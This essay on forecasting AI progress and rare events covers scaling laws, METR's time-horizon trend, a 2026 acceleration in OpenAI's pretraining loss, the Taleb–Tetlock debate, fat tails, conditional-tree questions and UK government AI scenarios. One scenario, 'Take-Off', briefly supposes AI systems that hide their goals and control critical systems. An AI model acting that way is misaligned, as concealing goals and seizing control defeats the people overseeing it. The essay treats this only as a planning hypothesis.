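Much of the early confidence in AI trends came from the scaling laws of 2020. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its average prediction error is called the loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on unseen text falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, as the podcast CoRecursive summarises it. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed amount always cuts the loss by the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%. Developers could estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

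The scaling laws of 2020 are now a poor guide on their own, partly because the same computing power produces better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. A curve from 2020 that related loss to computing power alone would not have accounted for either gain.

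The other is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the models improved greatly in that time. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

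What happened in AI in 2025 is good evidence for trusting trends that measure results. Many signs suggested that pretraining had stalled, and they were largely correct about OpenAI's released models. But anyone who took them to mean that AI progress was about to slow was wrong, because reinforcement learning had replaced pretraining as the source of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's time horizon also kept doubling.

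### What a forecaster cannot get from a trend

Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend until someone has started measuring it. METR published its task-length series only in 2025, when it could reconstruct the earlier years by testing old models. Results can also exceed the range that the tests cover well. From May 2026 until the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

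Companies keep many of the most useful data series private. In November 2026, METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that Anthropic's progress on a capability index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but outsiders could not check its reasoning.

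Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model will be able to do, which is what matters to a government worried about cyberattacks. Loss is an average over many predictions, so a model can lower it by getting slightly better at punctuation or by learning to follow a long argument. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

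Task length has a similar weakness, since METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on the work AI does inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

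If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, or five doublings, performance on real work would trail the chart by only about 18 months. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing. If so, the trend on clean tasks overstates both the level of performance on real work and how fast it is improving.

### The break in early 2026

The clearest recent break in an AI trend appeared in pretraining loss. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the measurements for METR.

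The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They use log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, averaged over all the pieces. Lower values mean better predictions. If a model gives two correct pieces probabilities of 50% and 25%, the values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04.

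METR fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. At the new rate, models improve as much in nine months as they previously did in five years.

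The speed-up at OpenAI is more likely to be real than an artefact, even if "seven times" is too precise. Anthropic's loss, published in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The result is still uncertain, because two lines joined at a freely chosen point will always fit at least as well as one, a problem a commenter raised about METR's other series in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. The size of the speed-up also depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of four to ten times. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

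Two indexes that combine many capability tests show no break to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they work through a problem in a long written answer, so test scores can rise without a fall in loss, and the two trends need not change together. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have announced a dramatic acceleration in 2026, though the indexes continued on their old trend.

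### Did any faint sign give notice?

A few faint signs pointed to the break in the trend, but none indicated its size. One was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, and so was well below the flat trend of its time. This supports Raschka's view that pretraining never hit a ceiling. But OpenAI had not published the loss, and the public saw an expensive model that disappointed many users. People could easily have read it as evidence that larger models were no longer worth building.

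By late 2025, some commentators on AI forums expected pretraining to yield gains again. They pointed to rumours of new methods and to new hardware that would make larger models practical. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that such public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem it could apply the accumulated research and computing power all at once.

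This explanation is plausible, but gw wrote it after seeing the chart, when it is hardest to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Brockman's remark also came at about the time of the break, so it gave no lead time, though it did come eight months before the data. When a company keeps its measurements secret, a faint sign can still alert outsiders to a change before they see the data.

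How far to extend the new line depends on the cause. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI is speeding up the research, the faster rate could last or increase. There is the same disagreement about the acceleration at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's online thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress on a capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both accelerations may reflect the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic reached later. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar point about METR's series, where a one-time gain of this kind might bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

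### Using signs to look for breaks

A forecaster can take the trend as the default and treat a faint sign as a reason to suspect a break. This addresses the main weakness of trend extrapolation, that breaks take time to show up in the data. Suppose individual models usually fall within a factor of two of the trend line, and the doubling time suddenly drops from 7 months to 3.6. It would then take more than seven months for new models to rise clearly above the old range. A forecaster who had noticed a new training method could start looking for a break earlier.

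Signs are also more useful when the forecaster uses them this way. In the earlier worked example, a flag was right only 7.5% of the time because just 1 candidate in 100 was real. Breaks in established AI trends seem more common, with at least two in major series since 2024. If the chance of a break in a given series were 1 in 5 each year, the same flag would raise it to 67%. Real signs are probably less informative than that flag, but one that doubled the odds would still raise the chance from 20% to 33%.

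The forecaster can then keep two trend lines and divide probability between them. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would go from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours by about July 2028. If the doubling time were a third shorter, it would do so by about January 2028. When there is a credible sign of a break in the trend, the forecaster should shift some probability towards the earlier date and write down which measurements would confirm the break, and by when. If the next few models fit the original trend, the forecaster should shift that probability back.

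## Whether to estimate unlikely events or only prepare for them

Forecasters can use past data to divide probability between two trend lines, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of a blockade of Taiwan or an AI-run cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Philip Tetlock disagree about how to handle unlikely high-impact events. Taleb, a former options trader who studies risk, thinks nobody can forecast the largest events from past data, and that the probability of a yes-or-no outcome ignores the size of the loss. He would rather make institutions robust enough to withstand shocks they did not foresee. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran forecasting tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. He objects to vague warnings because nobody can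 check them, and he thinks good methods can improve at least some estimates of small probabilities.

### How wild cards became a subject of study

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the Institute for the Future in California and the French firm BIPE Conseil first defined wild cards in 1992. The American futurist John Petersen popularized the term a few years later with his book *Out of the Blue*.

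Petersen set four conditions for a wild card in an extract from the book, *Wild Cards* (2001). A wild card affects people all over the world, could disrupt their lives for better or worse, lies beyond the control of any single institution or person, and moves fast. The last condition rules out many large changes. For example, women's mass entry into the workforce in the 1950s surprised people and changed whole economies, but Petersen did not count it because societies had time to adjust. He listed AI among the developments that could trigger a wild card, along with nanotechnology and contact with extraterrestrials.

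These conditions help planners decide whether an event belongs on the list, but not how much money to spend on it. Later authors sorted the events in other ways. Planners using Marcus Barber's 2004 grid first look for their organisation's weak points and then consider what kind of event would break the organisation. Barber also noted that several small events in a row can do as much damage as one large one. Victor van Rij separated wild cards that people cause, such as terrorist attacks, from natural ones, such as volcanic eruptions, because their early signs appear in different places. Hiltunen sorted changes by speed and found that some standard examples of wild cards did not fit the usual definition.

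Planners can do all this without estimating how unlikely each event is, but that makes their lists hard to judge afterwards. In *How “Wild Cards” May Reshape Our Future*, Petersen (2009) wrote that some scenarios from his book no longer looked so wild, including a stock-market crash and terrorism that overwhelms a government's defences. This could mean that he chose well or that he was wrong to call them unlikely. Readers could have checked if he had given each one a probability and a date. Even a list without probabilities has some use, because long-term plans typically assume that existing trends will continue without major disruption, as Bengston points out in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*.

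### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose that a company faces a 20% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The average losses are:

0.20 × 10 = 2

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Suppose a company faces a 20% chance of losing 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The second loss is twenty times less likely, but its expected loss is five times as large. If better forecasting moves the first estimate from 20% to 25%, the company's total expected loss rises by only 0.5 units, whereas moving the second from 1% to 2% raises it by 10.

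*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the example of a trader who infuriates the boss by saying the market will probably go up while betting that it will fall. Invented numbers show how the bet can make sense. If the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, the average result is a fall of 1.1%. The trader's forecast will be right nine times out of ten, but anyone who invests based on it will lose money on average.

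Taleb and Tetlock once agreed about this, in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). The paper distinguished yes-or-no "binary" predictions from "vanilla" exposures, where the result can take many values. Real-world exposures are mostly vanilla, and binary predictions capture them poorly. One of their examples, which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is the First World War. A few observers in the early twentieth century saw that the European powers might go to war, but almost no one foresaw that the war would kill about twenty million people.

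AI forecasting has the same problem. The question "Will an AI-run cyberattack cause more than $1 billion of damage by 2028?" resolves yes whether the damage is $1.1 billion or $500 billion. A tournament can add questions with thresholds of $10 billion and $100 billion, which helps. But as Taleb notes, it would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets to match an open-ended loss exactly.

### What a fat tail does to an average

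A few extra questions are enough if very large losses are extremely rare compared with large ones, but not if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that a single extreme case can outweigh all the others. Deaths in wars have a fat tail, while human height has a thin one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

For large losses, a common model of a fat tail is:

P(X > K) = (L / K)^α

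This is the chance that the loss X exceeds a threshold K. L is a constant that sets the scale, and α, the tail index, determines how quickly larger losses become less likely. A smaller α means a fatter tail. The expected loss from events above the threshold has two parts, which Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out:

Expected loss above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, from K to infinity

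The first part is the probability multiplied by the loss at the threshold. The second part adds any loss beyond the threshold, which a yes-or-no forecast doesn't measure. The table assumes a 10% chance that a cyberattack costs more than $1 billion.

| Tail index α | Chance of more than $1 billion | Chance of more than $10 billion | Expected loss from attacks above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.01% | $150 million |
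| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | $200 million |
| 1.15 | 10% | 0.7% | $767 million |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | No finite figure |

In the last row, a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. Each tenfold increase in the loss therefore adds the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. A forecaster who correctly says 10% would get full marks in every row, even though an insurer would need very different reserves from one row to the next.

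Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found that the death tolls had an extremely fat tail, with an estimated tail index below 1. The world's population limits how many people a pandemic can kill, but that limit is so far above most pandemics' death tolls that the average past toll is a poor guide to the next one.

Such tails often come from processes that multiply, such as contagion, rather than from separate events, such as car crashes. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, add that small errors in a growth rate become huge errors in the outcome, and that these errors on balance raise the expected outcome. In the previous section's three-year forecast of AI task length, shortening the doubling time by a third gave 512 hours, and lengthening it by a third gave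 23. The average of the two is about 270 hours, roughly four times the central forecast of 64.

Damage from AI could plausibly have a fat tail, because software is easy to copy and one flaw can affect every copy at once. But the record of AI accidents is too short to estimate how fat the tail is.

Taleb advises adjusting to the existence of extreme unlikely events, which he calls Black Swans, instead of trying to predict them. In "On the Plumage of Birds", the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he gives them three attributes: nothing in the past points convincingly to their possibility, their impact is extreme, and afterwards people invent explanations that make them look predictable. Whether an event qualifies depends on the observer, so the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the attackers. A wild card, by contrast, may be an event that somebody had listed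 as a possibility years earlier.

Robustness can be a physical defence, such as the Dutch dykes, which engineers build for extreme rather than average sea levels. It can also mean being able to benefit from good surprises. In Taleb's "barbell" strategy, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2018) describes, an investor combines very safe investments with some that could pay off enormously. Robustness is politically difficult. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to lock their cockpit doors just before September 11. The law prevents the attacks, so nobody learns that it was needed, and pilots complain about the expense.

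### The argument between Taleb and Tetlock

In their 2020 paper on pandemics, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that tournaments cannot measure the risk of extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to do that. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted better answers to geopolitical questions that would resolve soon, such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall in 2013.

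The evidence for Tetlock's methods is strong on such questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how his team won the tournament by training forecasters, grouping the best ones into teams and combining their estimates with better formulas. Across more than 400 questions over four years, his team's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information.

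But the organisers chose questions about events that experts had put between 10% and 90% likely, and success with events that have a 30% chance may not carry over to those with a 0.1% chance. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably falls towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. Tetlock had doubts about forecasting long before Taleb attacked him. According to Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, his 2005 book showed that accurate long-term political forecasting is close to impossible, which is why he later turned to near-term forecasting.

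Tetlock and his colleagues see estimating unlikely events and preparing for them as complementary. In their illustration, ordinary forecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms on 67% of harmless cases, while superforecasters need to accept only 50%. Someone who fears disaster as much as Taleb does can tolerate many false alarms, but will still have fewer of them with better forecasters. Taleb and his colleagues rejected this in their reply, arguing that counting false alarms suits medicine but not insurance, where the size of each loss matters. Tetlock remembers his joint paper with Taleb as recognising that the two approaches complement each other, but Taleb says it claimed the opposite.

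Tetlock's argument about precaution is stronger than Taleb's. Taleb wants strict precautions only against systemic risks that multiply, and he accepts that some alarms are frivolous. Someone therefore has to decide which alarms to take seriously, which requires at least a rough judgement of probability. Tetlock and colleagues warn that without one, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

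They also ask what an American president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask in reply whether it makes a difference to anyone if a forecaster refines the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

Whether an unlikely event's probability is worth estimating depends on the decision. If preparations cost $5 and would prevent a $100 loss, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% would therefore change the decision, but raising it from 15% to 17% would not. A decision-maker often needs to know only whether the probability is above the threshold, which is much easier to judge than its exact value.

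Taleb's strongest mathematical point is that this line can be very hard to place when the tail is fat, because the size of the loss is so uncertain. In the model above, the threshold that a loss exceeds with probability P is L × P^(−1/α). If the tail index α is 0.5, an error of a factor of two in the probability produces an error of a factor of four in the threshold. Anyone who builds defences has the same problem. Dutch engineers decide how high to build a dyke by estimating the tail from records of the sea. Designers of defences against AI accidents have no such records, so even if they choose robustness, they still have to guess how large an accident to prepare for.

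### When the argument behind a small number is wrong

Some estimates of rare events come from a scientific argument instead of a forecaster's judgement. In 1999, for example, physicists calculated an upper limit on the chance that a new American particle collider would destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation like this gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

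P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the report, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1%. Then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would barely change if the report's figure were one in a trillion instead of one in a billion. With a world population of 6.5 billion, roughly that of 2008, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to 65,000. Ord and colleagues used a lower risk for the flawed case, 1 in 1,000, and still arrived at a total of one in a million.

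A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. The safety argument for the American collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the estimated risk of less than two in a billion per year.

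That collider had already run for five years when two researchers found a flaw in its safety case. The physicists had taken the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only have observed survival, since nobody would be alive to record the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw is therefore a reason to trust the original figure less, but it does not mean that the danger is real. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

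Allowing for error in a near-zero risk estimate nearly always raises it, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of a way in which that could destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk is the same 1% when both are flawed, the total risk falls to about 1 in 100 million. As with copied signals, the gain disappears if the second argument shares the first one's assumptions.

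For the most debated AI risks, this correction makes little difference, because the estimates are already high. Adding 1 in 100,000 to a 10% risk leaves it at almost exactly 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the "Pascal's mugging" objection, that anyone could demand action by naming a tiny chance of an enormous loss, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The correction matters more when an AI developer claims that some failure has a one in a million chance, since the claim can be no more reliable than the tests behind it.

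### Why scoring teaches little about rare events

Superforecasters improve partly because they get scores, usually Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Now suppose that an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. On average, the mistake adds this much to the score:

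(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

This penalty is very small, even though the forecast is ten times too high. Forecasting 50% when the true probability is 60% adds a penalty of 0.01, more than 120 times as large. A forecaster who wants to win a tournament should therefore spend most of their time on questions with mid-range probabilities and very little on rare events.

Luck makes this worse. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, each about an event with a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster correctly says 1% every time while another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% wins. Even with 1,000 questions, the worse forecaster still wins about 7% of the time. Luck matters in ordinary tournaments too. In a model with 100 questions whose true probabilities run from 5% to 95%, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) gives a perfect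 forecaster an average total of 16.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 from luck alone.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score for extreme risks, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. OpenAI uses the same formula to measure how well its models predict text. The table shows the average extra penalty for three mistakes.

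| Mistake | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 50% when the truth is 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

The logarithmic score penalizes mistakes about rare events much more heavily, and it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. But rare events are just as rare under any scoring rule, so the worse forecaster would still win the tournament of 100 questions 37% of the time.

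Forecasters can get feedback sooner by also predicting smaller events of the same kind. If someone's estimates for cyberattacks that cost $10 million and $100 million prove accurate, their estimate for a $10 billion attack deserves a little more trust, but only a little, because the largest attacks may have different causes.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also look for near-term events that would change their forecast of a distant one. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such events. The distant question was whether AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100.

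Between May 2022 and October 2023 the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for an estimate of the risk of extinction, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The interviewees usually chose events for several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, which produced a tree of possibilities. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event happened and if it did not.

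An event is informative if it is reasonably likely and would also change the estimate a lot. Suppose that a forecaster puts the long-term risk at 5%. Event A has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 23%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 3%. The two must average out to today's 5%:

0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%

Event A would move the estimate up by 18 percentage points one time in ten and down by 2 the other nine, an average change of 3.6 points in either direction. Event B would raise the estimate to 50%, but it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the average change is less than 0.1 points. Asking about event B is therefore much less useful, even though the event is more dramatic.

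The institute compared 13 of its questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the institute's were nine times as informative on average. The table shows, for some of the questions, how much of the uncertainty about extinction the superforecasters expected the answer to remove.

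| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response? | Institute | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems take away basic rights from many people in a country by 2030? | Institute | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn? | Institute | 1.68% |
| Does a long-standing bet on the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for human, succeed? | Popular | 0.27% |
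| Do machines match human intelligence? | Popular | 0.14% |

The questions have detailed criteria. The answer to the one about basic rights is yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Beating the popular questions was not very hard, because nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. The group of eight was also small, and some of its forecasts took a minute or less. The scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether the events precede a catastrophe. The experts, whose average estimate of the extinction risk was 17%, also preferred somewhat different questions from the more sceptical superforecasters. The two best questions in the table are about events in which AI has already done serious harm, which would leave little lead time.

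Still, the method makes part of the dispute testable. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasting, along with the extinction question. From 2030, researchers can score the near-term forecasts and check whether people change their minds as much as they expected to. The link between the near-term events and extinction will remain a matter of judgement.

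### Stress-testing against five scenarios

The British government, by contrast, prepares without estimating probabilities. In June 2026 its Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios that updates one from 2023.

For the first set, the office chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the internally inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new set uses six factors: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

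| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and AI beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best | Considerable losses | Attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most of what a remote worker does, with people still involved | Some losses, many new roles | Allies agree on standards, and systems are mostly secure |
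| Transformation Economy | AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and people drop out of most tasks | Large losses among office workers | Systems are generally safe, but Britain depends more on the US |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems hide their goals and control critical systems |

All five scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it would fare. Suppose the tax office wants to sign a five-year contract with one American company to process tax returns with AI. In Augmented Growth, the contract works well. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, competition drives prices down and the tax office is stuck with an expensive supplier. In Transformation Economy, the contract deepens the country's dependence on the US. In Take-Off, it gives an untrustworthy system control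 over the state's income.

In the test, a shorter contract and data in a format that other suppliers can read are cheap changes that would help in at least three of the five scenarios and do little harm in the others. Keeping enough trained staff to process returns by hand would help in the Take-Off scenario, but it costs much more. If the staff cost £10 million a year and would prevent a £500 million loss, they are worth keeping when the chance of needing them is above 2% a year. A tax office that lets them go has in effect judged the chance to be lower, even if nobody estimated it explicitly.

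Scenarios cover only what their creators thought of. Cirillo and Taleb argue that fat tails undermine scenario analysis as well as single forecasts, since the worst case on a list may be much milder than the worst possible case. Flexible measures, such as being able to change suppliers, are less limited by this problem than measures designed for one scenario, because they may also help in situations nobody described.

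The Government Office for Science gave no likelihoods for its scenarios, reasoning that nobody can resolve deep uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. This avoids false precision, but it makes the scenarios hard to update. The office cited METR's time horizon of 12 hours, which had risen to about a working week by November. That increase presumably made the Slow Burn scenario less likely and the Take-Off scenario more likely, but officials who rely on the scenarios have no earlier probabilities to revise.

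## Could past turning points have been seen coming?

People have to notice in time that something is changing, whether they put probabilities on unlikely events or only prepare for them. After a surprise, it usually looks as if they could have noticed. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of true signs of the Japanese attack in 1941, but had them mixed in with a much larger number of misleading ones.

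American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. That autumn they decoded a request from Tokyo for its consulate in Honolulu to report where in the harbour each warship lay. In retrospect, the request looks like preparation for an air raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and other evidence pointed to an attack on the Soviet Union, the Philippines or the European colonies in South-East Asia. On November 27, Washington sent commanders in Hawaii a war warning. The army commander there thought sabotage was the main danger, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

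People who know an outcome find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He described a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal to students and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%. Students who were told that the war had ended differently gave that ending a higher probability than students who did not know the result. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they did not, and they still rated it too likely.

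Finding early signs of a surprise proves little. A fair test also needs forecasts written down before the event and some idea of how many similar signs were not followed by a surprise.

### Two government forecasts

In June 1937, a committee advising President Roosevelt published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a survey of inventions and their likely social effects. It was optimistic about early warning, arguing that inventions give signals before they arrive and often take about 30 years to go from first development to full use.

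Critics usually say the report missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar and jet engines. None of the four is among the thirteen inventions the committee singled out as likely to come into wide use soon. Those thirteen included television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker, all of which became common within a few decades. Two others on the list, petrol made from coal and "tray agriculture" (growing plants without soil), were adopted much less widely.

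Whether the committee should have spotted the other four depends on what it could have read at the time.

| Technology | Public signs by June 1937 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Physicists had split light atoms in 1932 | Nobody discovered the fission of uranium until December 1938 |
| Antibiotics | Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929 | Nobody knew how to purify it or make it in quantity |
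| Radar | The French liner *Normandie* had carried a radio device for detecting obstacles since 1935 | Armed forces kept the most advanced work secret |
| Jet engines | Frank Whittle had patented a design in Britain | Whittle's first engine had run on a test bench only two months earlier |

The criticism is unfair about nuclear energy, because the decisive discovery came eighteen months later. It is fairer about the other three, but each of their signs was one obscure item among thousands. The Second World War then made all four technologies advance much faster than the committee's 30-year rule implied. Penicillin went from Fleming's paper to mass production in about 15 years, and nuclear fission went from discovery to a bomb in less than seven. A forecaster who noticed every technical sign but didn't foresee the war would still have got the dates wrong.

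The second forecast is *Disruptive Civil Technologies*, which a consulting firm prepared for the US National Intelligence Council in 2008. It named six technologies that might affect American interests by 2025: treatments for ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet). AI was not one of the six, but it appeared as a part that some advanced robots might contain.

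Energy storage was an excellent choice, because cheap batteries have since changed both cars and power grids. Clean coal was a poor choice. Leaving out AI looks like the worst mistake, though an understandable one in 2008, when neural networks were an unfashionable specialty and their breakthrough in image recognition was still four years away. The selection also came from a longer list of candidates, so including AI would have meant dropping something that looked more promising.

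The National Research Council gave two reasons why people rarely mention a disruptive technology beforehand. They may not appreciate how disruptive it could be, as with the jet engine, or they may not see who would buy it, as with the World Wide Web. The council added that disruption often comes from combining technologies that people understand well. Assessing a list of technologies one at a time, as both of these forecasts largely did, is a poor way to find such combinations.

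### How often technology forecasts come true

We can learn little about forecasting in general from two famous lists of misses. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined a larger sample: 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half were good and timely predictions, but in computing and communications about 80% were, probably because chips improved at a steady rate throughout the period.

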